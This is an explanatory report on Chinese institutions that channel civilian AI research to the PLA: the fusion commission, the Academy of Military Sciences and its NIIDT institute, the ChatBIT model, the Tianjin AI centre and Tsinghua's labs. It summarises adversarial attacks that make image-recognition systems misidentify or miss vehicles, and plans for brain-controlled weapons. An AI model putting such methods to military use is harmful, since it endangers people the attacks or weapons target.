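# Chinese institutions that bring civilian AI research to the military: the Academy of Military Sciences, the Tianjin AI centre and Tsinghua's defence laboratories

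## Military-civil fusion and the commission that coordinates it

Military-civil fusion is China's strategy of joining its civilian and defence economies so that technology, people and money move between them. AI is one of its main concerns. Between 2017 and 2018, China set up several bodies to bring civilian AI research to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. They include a defence technology institute inside the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's highest research institution, an AI centre in Tianjin, and two laboratories at Tsinghua University in Beijing. All of them carry out a policy coordinated by a Party commission under Xi Jinping, but there is little public sign that they take orders from that commission.

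### From Deng's defence firms to Xi's strategy

Editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain *junmin ronghe*, the Chinese term for military-civil fusion, as an exchange in which the armed forces and the civilian economy supply each other with technology and other resources, to the benefit of both. The explanation appears in CSET's translation of a 2017 government document, *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*.

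At first, the policy mostly directed the defence industry towards civilian production. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced *junmin jiehe*, or civil-military integration, which encouraged state-owned defence firms to make civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications), according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). The priority was reviving a civilian economy that Mao's policies had devastated, and the army's needs came later, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. McFaul and colleagues credit Hu Jintao with introducing the newer term, fusion, in 2007. Official English translations often use "civil-military integration" for both terms, which hides the change.

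Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2014, according to China Brief's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* (2018), while The Strategy Bridge dates the formal launch to 2015. Deng had wanted defence firms to help the civilian economy, but Xi also wants civilian companies and universities to strengthen the PLA and to compete for contracts that had long gone only to a few state conglomerates.

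China Brief's *In Drive for Tech Independence, Xi Doubles Down on Civil-Military Fusion* records four shortfalls in military-civil fusion that Long Hongshan, chief engineer of the agency that regulates China's defence industry, listed in December 2017: too little planning from the top, too little opening of the arms industry, too little sharing of military resources and information, and too little defence technology passing into civilian use. The last two concern what the military gives to civilians, which foreign discussion of fusion tends to neglect.

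Military-civil fusion was modelled partly on the American system. Chinese state media often say that the private sector supplies 85% of the US military's core technology and that 80% of the military's suppliers also sell commercially. But the American system developed over decades of partnerships between government and business, whereas China is trying to build something comparable quickly and by state plan. The Strategy Bridge judged in 2019 that fusion was still more an aspiration than a reality. Some companies had little interest in working with the PLA, and others may have adopted the label mainly to get funding.

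### Why AI became a priority

AI strengthened the case for fusion because so much of the work happens outside the military. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, the University of California scholar Tai Ming Cheung (2025) describes how the Party's top leaders directly ran the effort to build China's first nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites, working through a special commission from 1962. That approach suits AI badly because private companies and universities have much of the talent, and the PLA cannot simply order a closed state programme to reproduce it.

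In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which made military-civil fusion one of its six main tasks. In *中共促進 AI 軍事應用之軍民融合策略初探*, a study of how Beijing uses fusion to promote military AI, the Taiwanese defence analyst 王 (2025) highlights support for command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment as the military uses the cabinet had in mind. A science and technology plan for fusion followed in August, with AI, biology and quantum technology among its priorities. In November Major General Lu Yueguang, a deputy head of the military's Science and Technology Commission, joined the strategy advisory committee for the cabinet's AI plan. A few months later, China Brief found it unclear which fusion projects that plan would support.

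Xi's report to the Party Congress in October 2017 used the term intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) for the military side of this. The PLA uses it to mean rebuilding its forces around AI, as the stage after mechanization and the adoption of information technology. It covers logistics, intelligence analysis and command-post work as well as autonomous weapons. China's defence white paper of July 2019 again called for faster progress in intelligentization.

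### The fusion commission

The Party leadership created the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development (hereafter "the fusion commission") on 22 January 2017. Its name has other English translations, including Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission. The 2014 founding date given in some reference works belongs to a separate Party group on cybersecurity. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, the fusion commission makes, coordinates and implements policy on bringing civilian technology into the military.

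Xi chairs the commission. His first deputies were Premier Li Keqiang, Party Secretariat head Liu Yunshan and Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli. Wang Huning, a senior Party ideologist, became a deputy in October 2017, and Li Qiang replaced Li Keqiang when he became premier in March 2023. The other members lead powerful Party, state and military organisations, but the authorities do not usually publish a full list.

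That seniority matters because fusion involves ministries, provinces and the armed forces, none of which can instruct the others. In February 2018 the Party, the State Council and the military leadership also jointly empowered the commission to clean up old laws and regulations that hindered fusion, according to China Brief.

An office does the commission's daily work. It has a secretariat, which also handles personnel; bureaus for strategic planning, coordination, and policy and regulation; and a centre that promotes fusion. In 2017 the office took over the duties of a department that had coordinated economic and defence development at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. The planner set that department up again in early 2019, so the office probably shares the coordinating work with it.

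Zhang Gaoli headed the office at first, though the job normally goes to a lower-ranking official, and Vice-Premier Han Zheng succeeded him. An executive deputy director of ministerial rank manages the office day to day. Jin Zhuanglong held that post until July 2022, Lei Fanpei followed, and Shao Xinyu appears to have held it since April 2025. The public evidence for Shao is state television's coverage of a Party conference that month, which is weaker than an appointment notice.

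### Who answers to whom

Xi chairs both the fusion commission, which coordinates policy, and the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA. Military leaders sit on the fusion commission, but command over military units runs through the CMC.

AMS is a PLA institution, so it reports to the CMC. The defence technology institute that AMS founded in 2017 reports to AMS. Both do work that serves fusion, and the fusion commission's policies presumably shape that work, but the commission does not command either institution.

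Another part of the CMC, its Science and Technology Commission, can fund and assign research. The CMC formed the commission in January 2016, during Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, from a committee in the PLA's former armaments department. It guides defence science strategy, organises work on advanced technology and promotes fusion in science. Observers often compare it with DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. The comparison fits the commission's role in finding new technology and paying others to develop it. It has supported work at Tsinghua on human-machine cooperation. In Shenzhen it set up a "rapid response small group" to find commercial technology the PLA could use soon. The Strategy Bridge lists human-machine cooperation and automatic target recognition among that group's early projects.

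The CMC's Equipment Development Department, like the Science and Technology Commission, buys civilian technology. 王 describes its military-civil fusion scheme, called Huiyan ("discerning eye"). Every six months, in principle, the department invites universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, provincial research bodies and private firms to submit inventions with military promise. It pays up to 2 million yuan for technology that still needs development, and up to 10 million for technology that could be used in military equipment within one to three years.

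The last group consists of city governments and universities, which establish their own organisations. Tianjin's government set up its AI centre with AMS. Officials in Foshan, in southern China, planned ten pilot projects with advice from AMS, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and defence companies. Shanghai's Minhang district and the Harbin Institute of Technology founded an institute for military-civil fusion uses of AI and robotics. Local officials also had an economic motive, since the national leadership had presented dual-use industry to them as a route to growth.

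China Brief counted seven large fusion funds in 2018 with a combined 362 billion yuan, then about $57 billion. A single fund in Foshan, with a stated size of 200 billion yuan, made up more than half of the total. Stated sizes of this kind are a poor guide to spending, so the total is better evidence of local enthusiasm than of how much research was paid for.

When a writer places the Tianjin centre or a Tsinghua laboratory "under" the fusion commission, the word describes a shared policy, not a chain of command. Finding out who directs such a body requires knowing who founded it, who appoints its head and who pays for its projects, and these may well be different organisations.

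The commission's staff have a direct link to at least one named body. In December 2017, 360, China's largest cybersecurity firm, set up the Cybersecurity Civil-Military Fusion Innovation Center in Mianyang, a city in Sichuan that is also home to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. China Brief reported that the company did so under the guidance of the fusion commission's own office. The centre was to find solutions for national cyber defence and work with a national engineering laboratory on using big data for security. The office's guidance did not amount to ownership, since 360 founded the centre itself. Shared policy alone would not establish a similar direct link for the other bodies.

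### The commission since 2019

The phrase "military-civil fusion" appears less often in recent Chinese documents. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, writes that the authorities censored the term in 2019 because foreign governments had come to see the strategy as a threat. Before that, the authorities had published policy papers, held trade fairs and encouraged open research on the subject. McFaul and colleagues also observe the decline but call its reasons unclear. Cheung's explanation fits the timing well but is not backed by a written order, so the motive remains a likely inference. The two accounts largely agree that the aim of tying the civilian and military sectors together continued after the term became less common.

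A broader term, the "integrated national strategic system", has partly replaced "military-civil fusion". Cheung shortens it to national strategic integration. It covers emergency reserves, infrastructure, supply chains and preparation for war as well as technology. Xi first used the term in 2017, at a meeting of the fusion commission. In four major Chinese news outlets and on the defence ministry's website, Cheung found fewer than 20 mentions a year on average between 2017 and 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023. That is still a small number for five outlets, and Cheung expects Beijing to keep the idea out of public view.

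In March 2023 China created a Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body above the ministries. Its duties include coordinating "the integration of military and civilian S&T development", according to CSET's translation of the official plan, *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023). The same passage abolishes four older leading groups on science but not the fusion commission, which suggests that the new body was not meant to take over all of the fusion commission's work on research. Naughton et al. (2023) saw early signs of a division of labour, in which the new commission would mainly represent civilian interests in dual-use technology. Military matters would stay with the fusion commission and with the leading group for the 995 programme, an advanced weapons effort that Beijing began after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade.

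Two details favour that reading. The new commission uses the civilian Ministry of Science and Technology as its executive body. In May 2023, two months after the reform, He Kun of the PLA's National Defense University still described the fusion commission as responsible for designing, coordinating and supervising the integrated strategic system. Cheung expects the two commissions to work side by side. State media reported the science commission's first meeting in August 2023, according to The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023). How the two commissions divide authority over dual-use research is still not public.

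The fusion commission's meetings are hard to follow. China Brief dates the third to 2 March 2018, with Xi in the chair, and Han Zheng attended a national conference on fusion work that October. The commission's office has had new executive deputy directors since then, which indicates that the Party has not quietly closed the commission.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 uses gentler language, at least as summarised in Xinhua's *China to harness new technologies in national defense education* (2026). It calls for more public awareness of defence and stronger unity between the military and both the government and the people. In November 2026, the Party's Publicity Department and a CMC department issued a separate plan for defence education, which asks for closer military-civilian coordination in that field. Neither passage assigns research to anyone. Xi came closer to the subject of research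 at a Politburo study session in July 2026, where he urged innovation-driven modernisation of the armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

Lianhe Zaobao's *中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026) describes the first major revision of China's National Defence Mobilization Law in 16 years. The revised text defines mobilization as turning economic and social strength into defence strength, and it adds advanced technology and emerging fields to the law's scope. The system it supports includes the army, local governments, companies and research institutes. The state tracks their resources in peacetime so that it can convert them quickly in war.

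## The Academy of Military Sciences and its defence technology institute

The PLA founded AMS in 1958 to study strategy and doctrine. Its best-known publication is *The Science of Military Strategy*, which foreign analysts read as an authoritative guide to PLA thinking. According to the Government of Canada's *Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies*, the 2013 edition identified the "first signs" of a future "unmanned, intangible, silent" kind of warfare. It predicted that intelligent, unmanned and stealth technologies would merge, and called for revolutionary changes in how armed forces organise and fight. AMS wrote about such technology at the time but mostly left others to develop it.

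### The reform of 2017

AMS was known for its strategists. In July 2017, when Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces reached the PLA's academies, the computer scientist Yang Xuejun became its president. Yang had run the PLA's National University of Defense Technology since 2011 and had led work on the Tianhe-1 supercomputers, one of which ranked as the world's fastest in late 2010.

In the same month, AMS founded the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (NIIDT) to work on new technology. About 120 researchers joined AMS in early 2018, and Xi visited that May to press for stronger military research.

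According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), the PLA reformed AMS so that it would combine emerging technologies with new ideas about how to fight. In principle, officers who write doctrine for drone swarms can now ask engineers in the same organisation what a swarm can do, and the engineers can learn which problems matter to commanders. It is hard to judge from outside how often this happens. As of 2024, the PLA had published no official guidance on how AI fits into its concept of intelligentized warfare.

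AMS has also kept its older role. In July 2026, its scholars attended a seminar at Tsinghua on the risks and governance of military AI, according to the university's centre for international security (CISS, 2026). The United Nations' disarmament research institute also took part.

### Who leads AMS now

Public records still list Yang as president. They list General Ling Huanxin, who took office in June 2023, as political commissar, the officer responsible for Party control. Such records can be well out of date, because Xi has been removing many senior officers and the PLA rarely explains the removals in public.

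In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 101 generals and lieutenant generals whom Xi had purged or possibly purged since 2022. Of the 35 officers Xi promoted to the top rank from 2020 onwards, 32 appear to have been investigated. Of the other three, one died and two were promoted in December 2025. Ling became a full general in June 2023, so he should be among the 32, although Lin and colleagues do not name him or anyone else at AMS. Three of the 32 were not purged, so the count does not show whether Ling is still in office.

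The evidence on Yang is thinner but more favourable. *China's Fourth Plenum 2025* (Chen and Shi, 2026) lists the 27 full military members of the Party's Central Committee who missed its October 2025 meeting, and Yang is not among them. The list does not cover alternate members, and Ling was one.

The investigations have also reached defence scientists. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) report in *PLA Watch #18* that in March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed from its roster three members who specialised in radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance. They argue that targeted investigations might improve coordination, but that a long and broad crackdown would threaten the concentrated expertise that weapons research needs.

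### NIIDT's three centres

NIIDT divides its work among three research centres. The AI centre studies algorithms, chips, big data, robot operating systems and cognitive radio. A robot operating system is software that connects a robot's sensors and motors to the programs controlling it, so engineers do not have to rebuild those connections for every machine. A cognitive radio detects which frequencies are busy or jammed and moves to a clear one, which would help drones stay in contact under electronic attack.

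Yang had worked on robot software before joining AMS. In *micROS* (2016), Yang, Dai and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology proposed an operating system for groups of robots that perceive and decide together. They organised each robot's behaviour as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a model from American military theory. In tests on football-playing robots, the software improved real-time performance. It could also coordinate warehouse machines or armed drones.

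A second centre develops unmanned systems. The third does interdisciplinary research on neurocognition (how the brain processes information), quantum technology and flexible electronics (circuits that can bend to fit skin or curved surfaces). Nearly all of these subjects have both civilian and military uses, and it is hard to tell from a centre's list of topics which projects are meant for weapons.

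### How civilian research reaches the institute

AMS draws on civilian science through recruitment and partnerships. It hires civilians, who can work for the PLA without becoming officers, which gives it more candidates to choose from. It has a cooperation agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest network of research institutes, and runs joint centres with universities and firms. Its partnership with Tianjin's government follows the same approach on a larger scale.

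Papers with both military and civilian authors are better evidence of joint research than the number of agreements and joint centres, which are easy to announce. NIIDT's researchers publish openly, sometimes giving their employer's English name as the Defense Innovation Institute of the Chinese Academy of Military Science.

One group has worked with Zhejiang, a leading civilian university, on ways to deceive image-recognition systems. Small, carefully chosen changes to an object's appearance can make such a system misidentify it, but the usual method, a printed patch, is easy for people to notice. In *RFLA* (2023), Wang, Yao and colleagues used reflected light instead. They placed coloured transparent plastic and a paper cut-out in front of a mirror to reflect a coloured shape onto the target. A program searched for the position, size, shape and colour most likely to cause an error.

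The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in digital tests across several datasets and models. In these tests, a program edited the coloured shape into each image at an exact position. The group also showed the attack working in physical settings with sunlight and a flashlight, where aim and lighting are harder to control. The work is dual-use because makers of self-driving cars need to know about such weaknesses and an army could exploit them.

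An earlier paper from the same group, *FCA* (2022), has a more obvious military use. Wang, Jiang and colleagues designed a pattern to cover a vehicle's whole surface so that detection software would miss it from many angles, at long range or when it was partly hidden. They presented this as computer-vision research, and it would suit a civilian test of road safety, but militaries have also long tried to hide vehicles from cameras.

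Other NIIDT work is ordinary engineering. Closely packed components in electronic equipment can overheat, so designers normally run a slow physical simulation of the temperatures in each possible layout. In *A Deep Neural Network Surrogate Modeling Benchmark for Temperature Field Prediction of Heat Source Layout* (2021), Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the temperatures instead, and compared ten network designs. The method would work equally well for civilian and military equipment.

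Open papers are a skewed sample of the institute's work, because the PLA has strong reasons to keep its most useful results secret. They do show that NIIDT employs capable researchers who take part in international computer science.

### ChatBIT

The best-known AI project linked to AMS is a chatbot called ChatBIT. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built it for military use by adapting Llama, a language model that Meta lets anyone download. The researchers came from institutions including NIIDT, the Beijing Institute of Technology and an AMS centre for military science information.

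The researchers began with an early version of Llama that had 13 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, and fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further to adapt it to a subject, at a small fraction of the cost of building a new one. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer questions that arise in operational decisions, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command.

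ChatBIT's developers said it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured capability, so the comparison is weak evidence of ChatBIT's performance. They also did not say whether the PLA had put the system into service.

Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which then prohibited military applications. The company had no practical way to enforce that rule on people who already had the model. It also said that a single outdated American model was unimportant given how much China was spending on AI. Within days of the report, Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

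Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT had achieved much, because it was trained on only 100,000 records, while large models are trained on trillions of words and word fragments. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch. But the small dataset does suggest that ChatBIT learned military vocabulary and formats more than any new ability to reason. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, considered the case important as the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes.

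### The turn to DeepSeek

Chinese models soon gave the PLA an alternative. In 2025 Reuters examined hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only one mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Sunny Cheung, who analysed several hundred tenders over six months, found that DeepSeek-related notices became more frequent during the year. Tenders are requests for bids, so they are stronger evidence of the PLA's interest in these models than of their actual use.

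In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Beihang University filed a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying targets. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they estimated would take human planners 48 hours.

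Reuters could not verify the Xi'an result. The stated rate is more than 200 scenarios a second, too fast for a language model to reason much about each one unless many copies run at once. A conventional simulation may have done much of the calculation. The researchers' comparison with human planners also does not show whether the assessments were good.

None of the DeepSeek projects that Reuters describes belongs to AMS. They show that Chinese military institutions adopted the model quickly, and AMS may well have done the same, but the ChatBIT paper is much firmer evidence of what AMS researchers have tried.

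AMS is one of several military institutions with plans or projects that have much the same purpose as ChatBIT. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) reports that the PLA National Defense University is interested in using language models to analyse intelligence, write code and speed up weapons development. A laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University has developed "Aiwu LLM+", which combines a language model with a virtual assistant for planning tasks in command systems.

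### Chips and export controls

A laboratory that switches to a Chinese model can still depend on foreign hardware. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, filed by academics at the National University of Defense Technology and at seven civilian universities with a history of defence research. The same institutions filed 15 AI patents that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The US Commerce Department banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022, but the documents do not show when the laboratories bought the chips, so they may have done so legally before the ban.

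Nvidia responded that recycling small quantities of old products does not enable anything new or raise any security concern. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

In December 2021 the US Commerce Department added one part of AMS, the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and eleven of that academy's institutes to the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to organisations on the list. A separate rule on military end users restricts exports of many technologies to the PLA as a whole, so it covers AMS and NIIDT whether or not they are on the list.

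### Obstacles that Chinese experts describe

Chinese defence specialists are often less confident than the project announcements suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed barriers to developing or using it. PLA-affiliated researchers wrote 20 of these, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the rest gave no affiliation.

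Many of these experts thought AI could help China catch up with or overtake the United States, but worried that the PLA was still behind. Some of the problems they raised affect any modern military, such as protecting networks from cyberattack, keeping communications working during heavy fighting and giving commanders systems they can trust. Several writers feared that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces, or start or escalate a war.

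Other problems may be especially serious for the PLA. The experts described weaknesses in its high-end sensors and in how it collects, manages and analyses military data. They also found its technical standards, testing and evaluation inadequate. A model trained on poor data may fail in combat, and weak testing makes it less likely that anyone will notice the problem beforehand. ChatBIT's undefined performance measure is a small example of weak testing.

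These articles are limited evidence because their authors may not know about classified work, and censorship or caution may have removed the harshest criticism. Bresnick therefore counted recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. This is reasonable where open criticism can damage a career, but it may overstate some problems. The articles also predate DeepSeek's rise, so they cannot show whether better models have eased any of the difficulties.

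More recent evidence suggests that reliability is still a concern. War Skull, a Chinese war-gaming system whose second generation appeared in 2020, adapts its strategy to different opponents, but Defense One reported in 2025 that its value in real combat was uncertain because complex situations produce unpredictable behaviour. In 2026 Morris and colleagues found PLA writers warning of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and weaken a commander's authority. PLA writers also call for both greater autonomy and firm human control, without settling how much of one the PLA would give up for the other.

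## The AI centre in Tianjin

In October 2017, three months after AMS set up NIIDT, AMS and Tianjin's city government founded the AI Military-Civil Fusion Innovation Center (the Tianjin centre). Tianjin is a port southeast of Beijing with the administrative rank of a province, so its government can run its own industrial policy. The centre is next to the National Supercomputer Center in Binhai, the city's coastal district.

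### What each founder contributes

AMS's contribution is the better documented of the two. In late 2017 the General Office of Tianjin's government (2017) issued plans for AI and related industries, including one for military-civil fusion. Under that plan, the city and AMS would develop the centre through projects such as drones and an operating system for swarm intelligence, which lets many machines act as a group. Yang Xuejun, the president of AMS, had worked on similar software for groups of robots before taking that post, so the operating system project probably came from the military side.

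City officials had reason to want help from AMS, which could supply researchers the city would have struggled to hire. In a companion plan on recruitment, the officials described a severe shortage of leading specialists in several branches of AI, including swarm intelligence.

The city's contribution to the centre must mostly be inferred. Local governments that co-found research centres usually provide the site and some of the money. Tianjin probably did both, but the plan gives no budget, staff number or division of ownership for the centre. The supercomputer next door had more than 1,600 users across China, and officials wanted it to provide a computing service for AI, so the centre would be a likely user. But researchers can use a supercomputer remotely, so the centre's location does not by itself prove that it uses this one.

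Tianjin's recruitment plan also offered money to visiting scientists. A member of a national academy who worked in the city for at least six months a year for three consecutive years could receive a reward of 2 million yuan and 10 million yuan for research. These terms would suit senior AMS scientists who kept their main job in Beijing, if military staff were eligible.

### The action plan for 2018 to 2020

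The fusion plan covers 2018 to 2020 and looks ahead to 2025. CSET summarised it in English and considered it one of the most detailed of the many fusion plans from Chinese local governments. The plan's main goal for 2020 was a platform for joint military and civilian research that would serve six defence industries: aviation, space, nuclear technology, shipbuilding, weapons and military electronics.

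CSET dates the plan to 2018, when it took effect. The city's notice has a 2017 document number and refers to that October's Party Congress, so officials issued it within about three months of the centre's founding. They nevertheless listed an innovation centre with AMS as a task. The verb they used, *dazao*, can mean building something up as well as starting it, so they most likely meant to expand a centre that had only just opened.

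In its English summary, CSET describes cooperation on "intelligent operating systems", while the city's Chinese text specifies an operating system for swarm intelligence. That is a narrower subject with clearer military uses, although a warehouse company could also use software that coordinates many robots.

The Tianjin centre is easy to confuse with the Civil-Military Integration Innovation Research Institute, an older body in the same district. According to China Daily's *National defense-related science and technology* (2016), the institute dates from 2013 and helps bring new products and transferred technology to market. The action plan groups it with two other military partners, the National University of Defense Technology and the PLA Information Engineering University. Another task was to set up a military section of the Tianjin Cloud, the city's online news and government service,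 with data for defence education, recruitment and support for soldiers' families.

Officials used "intelligent technology" loosely. Besides drones and processors, the plan includes welding for rocket tanks, equipment for separating isotopes, and robots that strip rust from ships' hulls and repaint them. Some of these projects need little or no AI, so the plan's length is a poor measure of how much military AI research Tianjin intended to do.

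### How local firms were to reach the PLA

A private firm that wants military work has to find out what the PLA needs and obtain the right qualifications. Tianjin proposed to help with both through the joint research platform, which officials called a "through train" for civilian companies entering the arms industry. The platform would publish major projects and research needs of the state and the PLA. Local companies could apply through it for research or production tasks and for the qualifications to carry them out. The platform's staff would organise the applications and manage the resulting projects.

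The Ministry of Science and Technology and the CMC Science and Technology Commission were to guide the platform. The plan gives AMS no role and does not mention the fusion commission. Oversight was to be local, through regular meetings between city and military officials and performance reviews for city departments. A Tianjin company looking for PLA work therefore might not have dealt with the AI centre. The plan describes only how the platform was meant to work, and does not show that any firm won a contract through it.

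### Processors, software and brain signals

Several computing projects built on products that Tianjin firms already sold. Phytium, a local chip company, makes processors that Chinese institutions can use instead of foreign ones. City officials wrote in 2017 that its FT-2000 chip could replace Intel's server chips, though they gave no test results. They also wanted a new supercomputer processor for scientific computing and AI, with at least 256 cores, the units that calculate in parallel.

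Kylin is an operating system that the National University of Defense Technology developed and a Tianjin company now sells, an example of defence technology passing into civilian use. An organisation that runs Kylin on a Phytium processor depends less on American suppliers. CSET sees weakening the effect of foreign export controls as one of the plan's main concerns, and officials openly stated this aim for one project on machines that polish precision optics.

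Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine, had the widest range of proposed uses. In one common design, a person looks at one of several targets that flash at different rates, and software identifies that target from the rhythm of the brain's visual signals. Tianjin's researchers were to study how the brain responds to visual stimulation, then apply the results to wheelchairs for disabled people, unmanned vehicles and automatic sniper rifles. Officials hoped to begin commercialising the technology for medicine, entertainment and what they called the combination of people and weapons.

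A wheelchair and a rifle could share much of the same software for decoding brain signals, but a decoding error with the rifle could kill someone. Such errors are a serious obstacle because brain signals recorded through the scalp are weak and noisy. The plan sets no accuracy requirement for either device. Tianjin did have expertise in the field. A Tianjin University team under Dong Ming had built a system for testing brain-computer interaction in orbit, which China used on its Tiangong-2 space laboratory.

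### Money

Officials listed possible sources of funding in the plan without giving amounts, although CSET says the plan does not explain how the city would fund its aims. The sources were central government grants, the city's Haihe Industry Fund, new financial products from banks, corporate bonds and securities based on arms-industry assets. Tianjin had started the Haihe fund in March 2017 with 20 billion yuan of public money and hoped to attract another 500 billion from other investors, but the fund was for advanced manufacturing in general. The companion plan for logistics, by contrast, commits 20 million yuan a year from 2018.

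In May 2018 Tianjin announced AI funds worth 100 billion yuan, which were investment capital for the whole sector rather than the centre's budget. According to China Daily's *Tianjin to set up 100 billion yuan AI funds*, they would invest in industries such as intelligent robots, hardware and software. A sub-fund of 30 billion yuan was for intelligent devices and the modernisation of traditional industry.

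A separate 10 billion yuan fund is more relevant, because its stated purposes included military-civil fusion as well as robotics and integrated circuits. Officials also offered up to 30 million yuan to each national or provincial research institution that settled in Tianjin. The centre may have qualified for either.

By 2019 the city government had put 3.64 billion yuan into 911 projects under the 10-billion-yuan programme, and other investors had added 37.3 billion, according to China Daily's *Tianjin invests in intelligent technology to boost economy* (2020). The city's share averages about 4 million yuan per project, which is a better guide to what one Tianjin institution might have received than the headline figure of 100 billion yuan.

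### Research on silent speech

The centre's research includes *A novel silent speech recognition approach*, a September 2022 paper in which Wu, Zhang and colleagues set out to recognise spoken phrases from muscle activity instead of sound. They used surface electromyography, in which electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical signals of the muscles underneath, and recorded six muscles of the face and neck.

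The researchers recruited 28 healthy volunteers aged 23 to 32. Each volunteer spoke 100 short Chinese phrases ten times in a low voice. The phrases covered everyday needs of elderly and disabled people, such as asking for the toilet or calling for help. After removing mistakes, the team had 28,078 two-second recordings.

The team filtered out electrical interference and converted each recording into a map of how its energy at each frequency changed over time, a method taken from ordinary speech recognition. Their neural network first processed each muscle's signals separately to preserve their distinctive pattern, using filters of three sizes to detect both smaller and larger features. It then combined the results and chose one of the 100 phrases or "no speech".

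The network identified 90.76% of recordings correctly, against about 1% for random guessing, and beat the other methods the team tried. Muscle signals differ from person to person, so the researchers also recorded four new volunteers. A little extra training on these recordings improved the network's recognition of the volunteers' speech.

The volunteers were tested under easy conditions. They read phrases from a fixed list as each one appeared on a screen, and they spoke quietly instead of silently mouthing the words. They were also younger and healthier than the people the system is meant to help. Wu and colleagues write that silent speech recognition is still far from ready for everyday use.

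The stated purpose is medical, but soldiers could use a reliable version to give orders amid gunfire or without the enemy hearing them. However, running, sweating and turning their heads would disturb the signals from their skin.

The nine authors' listed affiliations are Tianjin University, the Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, the University of Science and Technology of China, and NIIDT. The last author, Dong Ming, is evidently the Tianjin University professor behind the Tiangong-2 system. A leading civilian group and a PLA institute therefore worked on the same experiment, which is stronger evidence of fusion in practice than anything in the action plan. The affiliations do not show who chose the research question, or whether AMS developed the method further for military use.

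Officials did not name silent speech among the centre's projects in 2017. It is closer to the plan's work on brain-computer interfaces and to NIIDT's research on neurocognition, so the centre's interests by 2022 were wider than swarms and drones. AMS would also have more reason to keep work on swarms and drones out of journals.

### A shorter name

The Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center is very probably the centre that AMS and the city founded in 2017. The city, the subject and the connection with AMS all match. The English names differ mainly in that this one omits "military-civil fusion", which fits the wider retreat from that term after 2019. But an English name on a paper does not prove that the centre formally changed its name, and the researchers may have shortened a long title for an international journal.

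The shorter name could make the centre's military origins easier for a foreign supplier to miss. The American rule on military end users could apply to AMS's work there whichever name the centre uses.

City officials continue to favour some of the same technologies. A newer AI plan from the Tianjin Municipal People's Government (2025), which runs to 2027, includes support for research on brain-computer interaction and "human-machine fusion", according to GMT8 Press (2025). TEDA, a development zone in Binhai, still lists Kylin and Phytium among the city's leading technology firms in *Tianjin Builds Stronger Momentum in AI Industry* (2026). Universities and companies can do all this work without the centre, so these documents are only weak evidence that the centre is still active.

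## Tsinghua University's two defence laboratories

Tsinghua was one of the first Chinese universities to study AI systematically, with a teaching and research group dating from 1978. It is a civilian university and, unlike AMS, is not under PLA command, but the military funds research there. In 2017 and 2018 the university announced two defence laboratories, which are easy to confuse.

### Two laboratories, one with a military sponsor

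Tsinghua launched the Military-Civil Fusion National Defense Peak Technologies Laboratory (the Peak Technologies Laboratory) in June 2017, four months before AMS and Tianjin founded their centre. It covered dual-use technology in general, a much wider field than AI.

The High-End Laboratory for Military Intelligence, where "intelligence" means AI rather than espionage, has a narrower purpose. The CMC Science and Technology Commission, which funds research on new military technology, commissioned it, so its known sponsor is part of the military, not the fusion commission. You Zheng, then a vice president of Tsinghua, described the laboratory in a June 2018 article.

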